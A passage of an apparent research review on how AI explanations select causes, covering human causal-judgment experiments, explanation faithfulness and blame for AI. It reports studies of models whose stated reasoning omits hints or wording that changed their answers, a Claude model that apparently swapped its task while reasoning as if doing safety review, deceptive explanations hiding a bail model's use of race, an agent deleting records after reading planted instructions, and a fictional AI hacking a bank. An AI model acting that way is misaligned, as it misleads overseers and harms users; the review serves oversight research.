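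Instead of copying human choices, a system could prevent this by telling users which rule it follows. Kirfel and colleagues point out that the opposite preferences would communicate just as well if everyone shared them. These experiments did not test whether users could set aside their usual habit once told the rule. The speaker was also a person, and people may interpret a machine differently. The researchers excluded 27% of recruits from one experiment and 33% from the other, mostly people who had not understood the set-up. Users of a real system will often understand less than the participants who remained.

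### Learning a hidden rule

In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) gave 298 people a harder problem than the one Ben's listeners faced, which was only to choose between two possible scenes. In each round of a game, the player drew one ball from each of four urns. The chance of a coloured ball was 90% for urn A, 60% for B, 40% for C and 10% for D. The player won with a coloured ball from C, or with coloured balls from both A and D. Urn B made no difference. Participants did not know this rule and had to work it out from ten rounds made up of four different draws, some of them repeated.

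One group saw only the draws and results. A second group also read, for each result, an explanation naming the causes that someone who knew the rule would be expected to select. The third group read explanations that named other causes.

| Coloured balls | Rounds | Result | Selected causes | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4 | Win | C | A and C |
| All four | 1 | Win | C | One of six alternatives, such as A and D |
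| B only | 1 | Loss | C | One of five alternatives, such as A |
| A and B | 4 | Loss | C and D | C alone or D alone |

The researchers calculated the causes with both the effect size model and the necessity and sufficiency model, rather than asking people to select them. The two models agreed on all four draws.

Everyone then predicted the result of all 16 possible draws. The group with selected causes got 12.76 right on average (80%), the group without explanations got 11.93 (75%) and the group with other causes got 11.01 (69%). Compared with no explanation, selected causes improved predictions and other causes made them worse, each by less than one prediction in 16. Both differences were statistically reliable.

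The group given other causes may have done poorly for a simpler reason than the lack of human-style selection. In four of the ten rounds, this group read that they won because of the coloured balls from A and C. But the ball from D was white in those rounds, so changing the ball from A would have made no difference, whatever had come out of C. The explanation suggests that winning takes both A and C, a rule that fits all ten rounds but gives the right result for only 10 of the 16 draws. It was among the most common rules participants inferred. Another common rule, that only C matters, also fits all ten rounds and gets 14 draws right, but it was popular only in the other two groups.

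No group received the complete list of causes throughout. Some people in the third group read that A, C and D were all causes, but only for draws that came up once. The experiment therefore compares a good selection of causes with poor selections and with no explanation, so it can't show that a good selection works better than a full account. Anyone who had read the rule would presumably have got all 16 draws right.

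Navarre and colleagues think the selected causes helped because listeners inferred what the explainer believed. They simulated an ideal learner that considers all 65,536 possible rules, prefers simple ones, and calculates how likely each explanation would be under each rule. For example, hearing that a loss was due to C and D suggests that D matters, which counts against a rule that involves only C. After all four draws, the true rule ranked 14th with selected causes, 67th without explanations and about 950th on average with other causes. Even with selected causes, the learner's top-ranked rule was that only C matters.

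Konuk later proposed, in *attention learning model*, that explanations only direct attention. In this model, a small neural network learns from the same rounds without reasoning about the speaker. Naming an urn multiplies its signal by *e*^α, and not naming it divides the signal by the same factor. If α is 0.5, a named urn has about 2.7 times the influence of an unnamed one.

If explanations only direct attention, an AI system can name whichever factors matter most, regardless of how people usually choose. But if listeners reason about the speaker's choice, the system has to choose as they expect. The urn game can't show which account is right, because the selected explanations always named C, which was both the cause people would be expected to name and the urn most worth watching.

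### The most useful cause depends on the goal

People also ask for explanations to decide what to do. If causal judgments track how effective interventions would be, as Morris and colleagues suggest, then human-style causes should be good guides to action. In the two-box game described earlier, the cause people select was never a worse target than the other. But that game let the player completely control the result of a draw, and people rarely have that much control.

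In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues varied the kind of control a teammate has in a game show, with 590 participants. Two switches come on at random, a common one 80% of the time and a rare one 20%. Depending on the version, the team wins or loses a point either when both switches come on or when at least one does. In the round to be explained, both come on. The teammate, who may act on one switch before the next round, knows the rule but not how likely each switch is to come on. She asks the participant why they won or lost a point. The participant can name either switch or answer that both explanations are equally good.

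The best switch for the teammate to act on depends on what she wants and what she can do. Each cell below gives her chance of success if she acts on the rare switch, followed by her chance if she acts on the common one.

| Rule and goal | Force the switch on or off | Raise or lower its chance by 20 points | Set its chance to 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, win a point | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.18 |
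| Both needed, avoid a loss | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Either enough, win a point | 1 / 1 | 0.88 / 1 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Either enough, avoid a loss | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.72 |

When both switches have to come on to win, forcing the rare one on gives an 80% chance of winning, and forcing the common one on gives 20%. If the team instead loses a point when both come on, and the teammate can cut one switch's chance of coming on to 10%, the common switch is the better target. Cutting it leaves a 2% chance of a loss (10% of 20%), while cutting the rare one leaves 8% (10% of 80%), because the common switch's chance falls by 70 points and the rare one's by 10.

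People usually prefer the rare cause when the outcome needs both causes and the common cause when either is enough. Following this preference leads to the better target in eight of the twelve conditions, makes no difference in two, and leads to the worse target in the other two, by only six percentage points. Copying it would therefore be a decent default in this game. The six-point difference can still matter, because a team that cuts the wrong switch is four times as likely to lose a point.

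Before giving explanations, participants chose which switch they would act on themselves. Most choices followed the table, and they correlated at 0.87 with a model based on these rewards. Participants' explanations also changed with the teammate's goal and options, but less sharply. In every condition, more people said both explanations were equally good than had been indifferent about where to intervene. For example, when either switch was enough for a loss and the teammate could cut one to 10%, participants tended to act on the common switch themselves, but their most common answer to the teammate was that both explanations were equally good.

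Kirfel and colleagues interpret this as a compromise between being useful and being accurate. Both switches really did cause the result, so declining to single one out is the most accurate answer. Their model scores each answer as

0.84 × (teammate's chance of success) + 0.16 × accuracy,

where accuracy is 1 for "equally good" and 0 for naming one switch. When the team needs both switches to win and the teammate can force one on, naming the rare switch scores 0.67, declining to choose 0.58 and naming the common switch 0.17. From these scores, the model predicts that 53% of people will name the rare switch, 38% will decline and 9% will name the common one. Across all conditions, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for usefulness alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone.

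This is good evidence that speakers adapt their explanations to a listener whose situation they know, but it doesn't show that listeners act better, because the teammate was fictional and nobody used the explanations. Participants had also just decided where to intervene, which may have led them to explain with interventions in mind. The adaptation is a problem for developers who use the usual ratings as a design target, because most of those ratings come from people who had no particular listener. A system trained on them would learn to explain without adapting to one.

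### Choosing causes for a particular listener

The alternative is to choose the cause that most helps this listener, whatever people would say on average. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, set this out formally. The listener starts with several possible causal models of the event and a probability for each. Hearing "E because C" rules out the models in which C was not a cause of E, and the listener then takes whichever action looks best. The speaker, who knows the true model, anticipates this and chooses an explanation accordingly. How good an explanation is depends on what it changes:

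goodness = listener's expected reward after hearing it − expected reward without it.

In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby, also under thatch, and asks why. For all he knows, the fire may have depended on the thatch alone, on the drought alone, on both together or on either one, and he considers these four equally likely. In fact it took both. Suppose that keeping his roof is worth 10 to Bob if thatch plays no part in fires and −10 if it does, while replacing it is worth −7. (These values are invented. In the original example, Bob would do best to replace his roof even without an explanation.)

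| What Bob hears | How he values keeping the roof | What he does | What he actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | Keeps it | −10 |
| "Because of the drought" | −3.3 | Keeps it | −10 |
| "Because of the thatch" | −10 | Replaces it | −7 |

Naming the thatch has a goodness of 3 and naming the drought has a goodness of 0. But if thatched roofs are common in the area and droughts are rare, an explanation chosen by the models of human selection would name the drought. This explanation may mislead Bob more than the table indicates. A listener who expects a helpful answer will assume the speaker would have mentioned the thatch if it mattered, and will wrongly conclude that his roof is safe.

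When the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants, Harding and colleagues suggest imagining a game. The listener faces the same kind of situation again, with its causes present or absent at their usual rates, and may change one factor, scoring a point if the outcome changes. If a fire requires both a thatched roof and a drought, changing the roof works only during a drought, and ending the drought works only if the roof is thatched. The rarer cause is therefore the better one to name. If either cause is enough, the same reasoning favours the more common one. On this account, people's usual choice of which cause to name is the one that would help a listener whose goals are unknown.

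The match with human judgments isn't perfect. Harding and colleagues write that their game becomes the effect size model if the imagined situations stay close to what actually happened. But their score is the chance that changing a factor changes the outcome. It leaves out the effect size model's adjustment for how much each factor varies. In the three-urn game, the player drew three coloured balls and needed only two. With stability at 0.73, the chance that changing a draw would change the result is 0.32 for the 95% urn, 0.26 for the middle urn and 0.14 for the 5% urn. People, however, rated the middle urn highest and the 95% urn lowest, so something besides usefulness to an unknown listener probably affects which causes people select.

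The account favours a longer explanation when the added information helps the listener enough to justify the extra words. Suppose Bob wants to confront whoever has been drinking his milk, and thinks it equally likely to be his flatmate Charlie, his flatmate Dana, or both. In fact it is both, and he gets a reward of 1 for confronting both and 0 for confronting only one. If he hears only Charlie's name, he has no reason to prefer confronting Charlie alone to confronting both, so his expected reward is 0.5. Hearing both names raises it to 1. The speaker should therefore name both unless the penalty for the extra words exceeds the 0.5 gain. The account also tends to favour causes the listener doesn't already know about, which fits the suggestion by Droop and colleagues that people cite causes they have inferred so that the listener doesn't have to infer them.

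Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows the true causal situation, wants only to help, and knows what the listener believes. The speaker must also know which decision the listener faces, or how likely each possible decision is, unless the imaginary game replaces the real decision. If Bob is just as likely to be deciding whether to leave the drought-prone area, naming the drought could be as useful as naming the thatch. A lender's system rarely knows what an applicant plans to do, and the lender may prefer whichever explanation attracts the fewest complaints. Harding and colleagues also assume that the listener has already thought of every relevant factor, but people often need an explanation because they haven't.

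Some evidence suggests that a simulated listener can pick out explanations that help real people. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues had 50 people write directions to hidden treasure on 24 maps. A language model turned each set of directions into a plan for a simulated player who could see only the nearby area. The researchers scored the directions by whether this player found the treasure, how far it travelled and how often it had to replan. They then gave directions of low, medium or high quality to 150 people. People with directions took routes about eight steps shorter than a separate group who had none, and each higher level of quality saved nearly four more steps. This supports judging explanations by what people do with them. But directions tell people where to go, so it remains unclear whether the same method would select useful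 causes.

### Tests with real AI systems

A brief search of papers posted since 2025 found no experiment that took explanations from a real AI system, varied whether they named the causes people would select, and measured what users learned or did. Lai and colleagues came close in their study of film reviews, but they selected words by relevance, not normality. The evaluation of CEMA collected only ratings and opinions.

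Other studies compare people who get an explanation with people who get none. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people tried to identify why an AI agent had failed, 37 with explanations and 33 without. Such a trial can show whether one kind of explanation helps, but not whether a different choice of causes would have helped more. The wider evidence is mixed too. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites one study in which implausible explanations made people underestimate an image classifier's accuracy, and another in which explanations made people better at telling whether share-price predictions were correct.

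*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people learn about a real model. In the study, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The change ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six, depending on the type of question. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

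## When does a human-style explanation hide what an overseer needs to know?

GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. That may do little harm to a curious user, but it could lead an overseer to approve a system they ought to stop. People tend to believe an explanation that names the cause they expected, whether or not that cause affected the system. A developer who tunes explanations to human intuition may therefore make them more plausible but less faithful.

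In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot reveal this loss, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, call it a misconception that people should get explanations they find intuitive. They describe image explanations that highlight whatever a person would look at. These encourage viewers to trust the model because it seems to use the same parts of the image they would. They also distinguish the actual reasons for a decision from reasons that would justify it. A lender might justify a refusal by truthfully saying that the applicant's income was low, when its model had relied on the postcode. People often give only justifications for their own actions and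 may not know their actual reasons, but Freiesleben and König think AI explanations should meet a higher standard.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that language models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, but it compared only a few models and used GPT-4o to judge plausibility. A correlation between models also cannot show how faithfulness changes when a developer makes one model's explanations more convincing.

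### Leaving out without making up

A good reply to the objection is that a system can first establish which factors contributed to its output, for example by changing each one and seeing what happens, and then choose among them as a person would. Its explanation would omit some causes but wouldn't invent any. Omission isn't a fault in itself, since every explanation of a large model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever exist, and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

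Some well-known evidence against plausible explanations does not count against this reply. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, along with an explanation that mentioned neither. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw this explanation than if they saw the model's actual rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can reproduce every one of a model's decisions and still mislead people about whether to trust it. But a selector that worked only from verified causes would not have produced their explanation, because the rules it gave were not the model's own. Those rules imitated the model's decisions by using other facts about defendants.

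Whether an omission is a false statement can depend on the explanation's format. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) describes a simple deception in which someone takes correct scores for how much each attribute contributed and changes the score for race or gender to zero. If the model used the attribute, the zero is false. A list headed "main reasons" that leaves out the attribute doesn't state that it contributed nothing, though readers may infer this.

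An explanation can hide a fault even when it invents nothing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes a hypothetical review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was too short. One part of a model selects words from the review, and a second part judges the review from those words alone. If developers have trained the first part to select the words that people would, it could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed" to produce that verdict. The explanation is faithful by the usual standard, because the second part received nothing else, but it would not show an overseer that the system reacts to the name of a country.

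That example is fictional, but experiments in the same paper show that selected words can carry hidden information. On a set of film reviews, a separate program predicted a model's verdicts from the positions of the selected words alone, with up to 62.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that nothing had prevented the model from using the positions, but it doesn't prove that the model used them.

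### The permission that nobody names

The problem also arises when an explanation gives the true cause of an incident and is not meant to hide anything. In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI agent that deletes customer records whenever it has broad write permission and reads a file containing any of three odd instructions. The agent has this permission in 95% of runs, and each instruction appears independently in 2% of runs.

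| Candidate cause | Share of runs | Correlation with deletion | Incidents left after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one odd instruction | 2% | 0.56 | 67% |
| Broad write permission | 95% | 0.06 | 0% |

In 10,000 runs, the agent deletes records about 559 times. Meeting a particular instruction raises the chance of a deletion from about 4% to 95%, while having the permission raises it only from 0 to about 6%. The instruction therefore correlates much more strongly with deletion. But withdrawing the permission prevents every deletion, while blocking that instruction still leaves about 376 caused by the other two instructions.

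The effect size model would select the instruction. Imagining only cases close to a real incident does not raise the permission's score much. After an incident with one odd instruction, with stability at 0.73, the instruction scores 0.97 and the permission scores 0.19.

If the overseer blocks this instruction, the next incident has a different trigger, which the system correctly identifies. Blocking both still leaves about a third of the original incidents. In practice, there would probably be many more than three odd instructions, and nobody could list them all in advance. The overseer could go on blocking instructions indefinitely, even though every explanation was true. Similarly, preventing one infection in Woodward's malnourished patient leaves the patient vulnerable to all the others.

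A selector that favours unusual causes overlooks standing conditions, such as this permission or the oxygen in a fire, because they hardly differ between cases with the outcome and cases without it. Training data is an extreme case because it is the same for every run of a given model, so comparing runs can never show what it contributed. An investigator would have to compare the model with one trained on different data. Yet developers and administrators can change training data and permissions, while they often have no control over what strangers write in a file.

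The instruction still correctly explains why the agent deleted records in this run and not in the one before. The permission may also be worth keeping, because the agent has it in roughly 8,900 runs that end without a deletion. But an administrator needs to know that the permission mattered before they can consider narrowing it, perhaps by letting the agent edit records but not delete them.

Human-style selection could even pick out the permission if the company had a rule against it. Suppose company policy limits agents to the access they need, and a developer represents the violation by lowering the permission's probability in the imagined cases from 95% to 5%. The permission then scores 0.24 and each instruction 0.12. The 5% is a guess, but the example shows that what a selector hides depends on what its developer treats as normal. If everyone at the company accepts broad permissions as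 normal, the explanations will rarely cite them as a cause.

### How people fill the gaps

Readers can miss an omission, which makes it more harmful. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would have raised an applicant's score. Seven of the nine assumed that the factors in this set had mattered most to the original score. That does not follow, because a factor may matter a great deal and still be missing from the set if changing something else takes less effort.

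*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) then tested 316 people online. Some saw a list of how much each factor had contributed to an applicant's score, with no further help. They correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that the list could answer. For the other questions, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation", and they chose it only 28.7% of the time. People who instead saw graphs of how the score would change with each factor chose it 16.4% of the time. The paper calls an explanation misleading if people easily read too much into what it leaves unspecified, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

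*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested whether true but irrelevant details could hide a glaring fault in a model. The model predicted which law graduates would pass the bar exam by failing every Black man and passing everyone else. It was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the data had passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

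The 83 participants, split into three groups, each judged whether eight candidates would pass an exam. All the information they saw was correct, but no group learned that the model used only race and gender. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the university where computer scientists had developed the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this, plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. Those profiles gave the candidates' real exam results. Giving the model's predictions instead would have made the pattern easier to see.

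People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Wrongly following the model accounted for 89.3% of their mistakes, compared with 75.3% for the others. They trusted the model more than the first group, which saw the least (25.3 against 16.8 on a questionnaire), and were more satisfied with the explanations than either other group. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other two groups. Ratings of racial fairness were 3.9 out of 7 in the first group and 4.8 in the other two, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ reliably.

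This result is strong evidence that accuracy alone does not make an explanation safe, but it is not evidence against human-style selection, because nobody varied whether the explanation named race or gender. Those were the only real causes of the model's output, so even a very short explanation that selected from the real causes would have exposed the problem. The result counts at least as much against the opposite policy of showing people everything.

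### Why approval cannot validate an explanation

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that experts may accept a wrong explanation that fits their beliefs, or reject a correct one because the model has found a pattern they do not know about. The paper cites studies in which people's trust in an AI's decisions, or their predictions of how well it would do, did not correlate with its actual performance.

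They also describe a correct explanation that is easy to misread. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but blood pressure also rises with age. A good model will take age into account, because a reading that is normal at 80 may be a warning sign at 30. An explanation tool will then report that age was important. A doctor could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older people, or could know that it isn't and wrongly dismiss the model. The model uses age only to interpret the blood pressure.

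The same thing can happen in an audit. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing an effect of sex from another measurement. The auditor cannot tell which from a true report that the model used sex. This weakens the case for treating either faithfulness or plausibility as a sufficient standard. An overseer needs to know what a factor did in the model and how it relates to the world, but most current tools report only whether the model used it.

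### Do language models report what changed their answers?

A selector that never invents causes needs a verified list of causes to select from. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it would be unwise to use a language model's stated reasons for its actions as that list, even though models can now produce such reasons fluently.

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make decisions such as whether to launch a medical or fraud-detection system. The models could first inspect safety evidence, usually at a cost, and had to explain their choice. When a model had skipped the evidence, Tafveez changed one feature of the situation and asked again.

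| Change | Selected decisions that flipped | New explanations that mentioned the changed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the evidence became free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| A named report might exist, instead of only background records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| A problem became more likely (Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

The models' explanations accurately reflected the effect of cost, but changing how the prompt described the evidence often reversed their decisions without being mentioned in the explanations. Sonnet 4.6's explanations also overstated the effect of a problem's probability. They nearly always mentioned it, although raising it seldom changed the decision. To an overseer, an explanation that weighs costs against probabilities sounds more like sensible risk management than one that attributes the decision to wording.

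Tafveez selected cases that a change might affect, so the percentages do not show how often models give incomplete reasons in general. Numbers are also easier to mention than wording. A model that cites a probability is not necessarily wrong, because it may have considered the probability even if it did not change the decision. The omissions are harder to excuse because the omitted changes did flip decisions.

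Researchers disagree about how serious such omissions are. A common test adds a hint to a question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its written reasoning does not mention the hint, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that three small models failed this test in at least 80% of the cases where they switched. But the paper argues that the test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning, because turning a huge computation into a few sentences always leaves something out, and the sentences that remain may still have influenced the answer.

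To separate the two, they had each model answer the same questions many times. If a model omitted the hint only for brevity, some of its other attempts should mention it. With the professor's hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer.

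The distinction is fair, but it offers limited reassurance to an overseer who reads a single explanation and never sees what the model would have written on its sixteenth attempt. The hints that stayed unmentioned were also the less respectable ones. Explanations sometimes mentioned following a professor, but almost never following a stray mark. Repeated sampling can help a developer find some missing causes, but it cannot show that none remain.

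Reasoning can also look responsible while hiding that a model has changed its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a Claude model whose reasoning read like a careful safety evaluation. The model had done that evaluation instead of its assigned task, but a monitor could see this only by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction. The reasoning again omitted a standing condition, one that had applied throughout the run.

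### Telling people what is missing

The simplest remedy is to list the causes that an explanation leaves out. In the bar exam study, people who saw more information noticed less, which is a reason to keep the list short. In the deletion example, one extra sentence would be enough: "The agent could delete these records because it has broad write permission, as it does in 95% of runs." A developer could list only standing conditions that the overseer can change, starting with those whose removal would prevent the most incidents.

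Xuan and colleagues tested a related remedy, a chatbot that told people when an explanation could not answer their question. Among those who saw the list of contributions, it raised the share of unanswerable questions they recognised from 28.7% to 49.7%. A fuller version, which also showed them a different explanation that did answer the question, raised the share to 65.7%, still leaving about a third unrecognised. The chatbot was not available during the final test, so people had learned something about the explanation's limits. They also answered more of the answerable questions correctly, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" every time.

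Showing participants several explanations side by side did not work in the interviews. They tended to choose a favourite and treat the others as confirmation of what they already thought. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) suggests choosing a second explanation to cover what the first leaves unspecified. This fits the chatbot results better than adding whatever information is available.

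Another remedy is to select different causes for different people. Freiesleben and König give the example of age in an automated decision. Advice on getting a better result next time should leave age out, because people can't change it, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know that age affected the decision. In the deletion example, an employee who asks why the agent behaved oddly that morning could hear about the instruction, while the administrator could hear about the permission. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about regulators, doctors and developers, who ask different questions about the same model.

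Separate explanations give the organisation more freedom to choose what each person sees. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, warn that when explanations conflict, a company whose interests differ from the user's could pick whichever suits it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) calls explanations cherry-picked if they highlight some evidence and ignore what contradicts it. An auditor would therefore need both the explanation users saw and the full set of causes the system selected it from.

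Developers could also score explanations by whether they help people find faults, instead of by whether people like them. An evaluator would plant known faults in some systems, leave others sound, and give overseers explanations of both. Without the sound systems, an explanation that made people suspicious of everything would score best. In the deletion example, the evaluator could let overseers make one change after reading the explanation, then count the incidents that remained. Blocking one instruction would prevent a third of the incidents, while removing the permission would prevent them all, so an explanation that led overseers to remove the permission would score higher. This test uses the idea that explanations should select causes to suit the listener's goal, which here is oversight.

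A good score would still not prove that an explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would catch more errors with this tool, yet none of its highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. An overseer who used it to repair the model would fix the wrong thing. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness, which developers can do on their own, before testing anything with users. That check is also imperfect because its results can vary between tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes.

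A stricter test is whether a reader can use the explanation to predict what the system would do if something changed. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses such predictions to train models. In one example, a user's stated opinion led a model to answer "no" to a moral question that it would otherwise have answered "yes". Before training, the model's reasoning did not mention the opinion. After training, the model argued for "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user, and answered "no", so a reader could tell that it would have answered "yes" without the user's opinion. This example does not show how often the training succeeds.

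All three explanations in the bar exam study would have failed both tests, including the one people found most satisfying. Three of the 83 participants partly worked out what the model relied on, one in each group, and nobody got it completely right.

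## What happens to blame when an AI is one of the agents?

Overseers read explanations of incidents partly to work out who was responsible. When the AI agent in the earlier example deletes customer records, they could blame the agent, whoever wrote the odd instruction, the administrator who granted broad write permission, or the company that built the agent. The models of shared responsibility came mostly from experiments about human agents, so a developer who wants a system to assign blame as people do needs to know whether people judge AI agents differently.

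### An AI hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies about a fictional AI that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In the first, 50 people read that a user called Henry Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI 80 as a cause of the losses and Brown 42. For blame, they rated the AI 78 and Brown 45.

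The second study varied how much the AI decided. When Brown told it to hack the bank, people rated him 82 as a cause and the AI 62. When he asked only for money, the ratings were 51 for him and 80 for the AI. In another version, he mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI set out to get money to increase its own influence. The ratings hardly changed, at 48 and 78. People's ratings depended on who had chosen the crime, but did not seem to depend on whether the AI had also chosen the goal.

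The but-for test cannot explain this pattern. When Brown ordered the hack, people thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI, yet they rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. Closeness to the outcome cannot explain it either, because the AI acted last. In earlier research on one person carrying out another's plan, people usually saw the person who carried it out as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as a tool with little choice, whereas a person can refuse.

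The third study swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. The table compares its causal ratings with those from the second study.

| Instruction | Who instructed whom | Rating of the instructor | Rating of the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Person instructed AI | 82 | 62 |
| Hack the bank | AI instructed person | 56 | 84 |
| Make money quickly | Person instructed AI | 51 | 80 |
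| Make money quickly | AI instructed person | 27 | 93 |

In every role, people rated a person 13 to 26 points higher as a cause than an AI that did the same thing.

People also rated the developer highly. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. People rated the developer 78 as a cause, compared with 86 for Brown, who had ordered the hack, and 54 for the AI. In another version, Brown asked only for money and the developer had not tested the AI's security properly. People rated the developer about as highly as the AI. Brown's rating was lower than in the version without a developer, even though this time he had also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping.

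Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous system does. Carro and Lagnado point out that their participants readily held people responsible. This is somewhat reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't show that the people the participants blamed deserved it.

The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although his request was the same. Like the role swap, this compares groups recruited for separate studies (their average ages were 38 and 45), so part of the difference may come from the samples. But if the effect is real, describing the product in more detail in an incident report could halve the user's apparent role. A system trained to match human ratings would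 probably also rate the user lower when given the more detailed description.

### Sharing a mistake with a machine

A month later, four experiments with 1,801 people seemed to point the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), two teammates at a bank process loan applications, and an audit finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. One teammate is always a person, and the other is either a second person or an AI. The story doesn't indicate which of them was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility with sliders, where 100 meant that all of it belonged to the first person.

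| Experiment | Person judged | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | An employee | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Oneself | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

People assigned more responsibility to the human teammate when the other teammate was an AI, even when that meant blaming themselves. The size of the harm made no detectable difference. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, because participants thought the employee had more freedom to act than the AI did. In the second experiment, this perceived difference in autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's share of responsibility rose. Participants answered the questions about autonomy and responsibility in one sitting, so the analysis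 can't show that their beliefs about autonomy came first. How much of a mind people attributed to the AI did not explain the effect. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, but the result appeared in all six comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

These results are compatible with Carro and Lagnado's. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person working with an AI to a person working with another person, whereas the first bank-hack study compared the AI with the person in the same story. In the first loan experiment, participants blamed the AI slightly more than themselves, assigning 52 points to the AI and 48 to themselves, but they still blamed themselves more than they would have with a human colleague.

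The stories also gave people different information about the AI. The bank-hack story stated that the AI had chosen to commit a crime. The loan story left open what the AI had done, and people apparently assumed that it had worked within limits set by others. Carro and Lagnado's closest match to the loan comparison is the role swap, and the two results agree, because people rated a human higher than an AI in the same role. Neither team ran a direct test, which would need a bank hack by two people and a loan mistake by an AI that had clearly acted on its own.

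Nyilasy and colleagues think that a rational participant would have split the responsibility evenly, since there was no evidence against either teammate. That is debatable, because someone who believes that bank employees can overrule their software has a reason to hold the employee more responsible. But the story never mentioned such a power, and a real bank employee may not have it. A system that copied this habit of blaming the employee would fault the loan officer when the records don't show who made the mistake. If the software had made it, the bank might then retrain the officer and leave the software unchanged.

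### Bail and driving

The wording of the question matters here too. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha asked about eight kinds of responsibility in two experiments with about 200 people each. Participants read real bail cases from Florida. In one experiment, either a human judge or an AI program had advised on the decision. In the other, the judge or the program had made it. Participants blamed the AI and the human about equally and saw them as equally causal, but they gave little blame to either, so a difference in blame would have been harder to detect. They agreed more strongly that humans had the task, the authority, the skill and the obligation to protect defendants or prevent new crimes. A developer who asked people "who is responsible?" without specifying the kind of responsibility could get either result.

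Of the eight kinds of responsibility, people agreed most that the judge or program should justify its decision. They expected this as much of an AI that decided bail as of a human judge. This is a good argument for some sort of AI explanation, but it doesn't favour any particular way of selecting causes.

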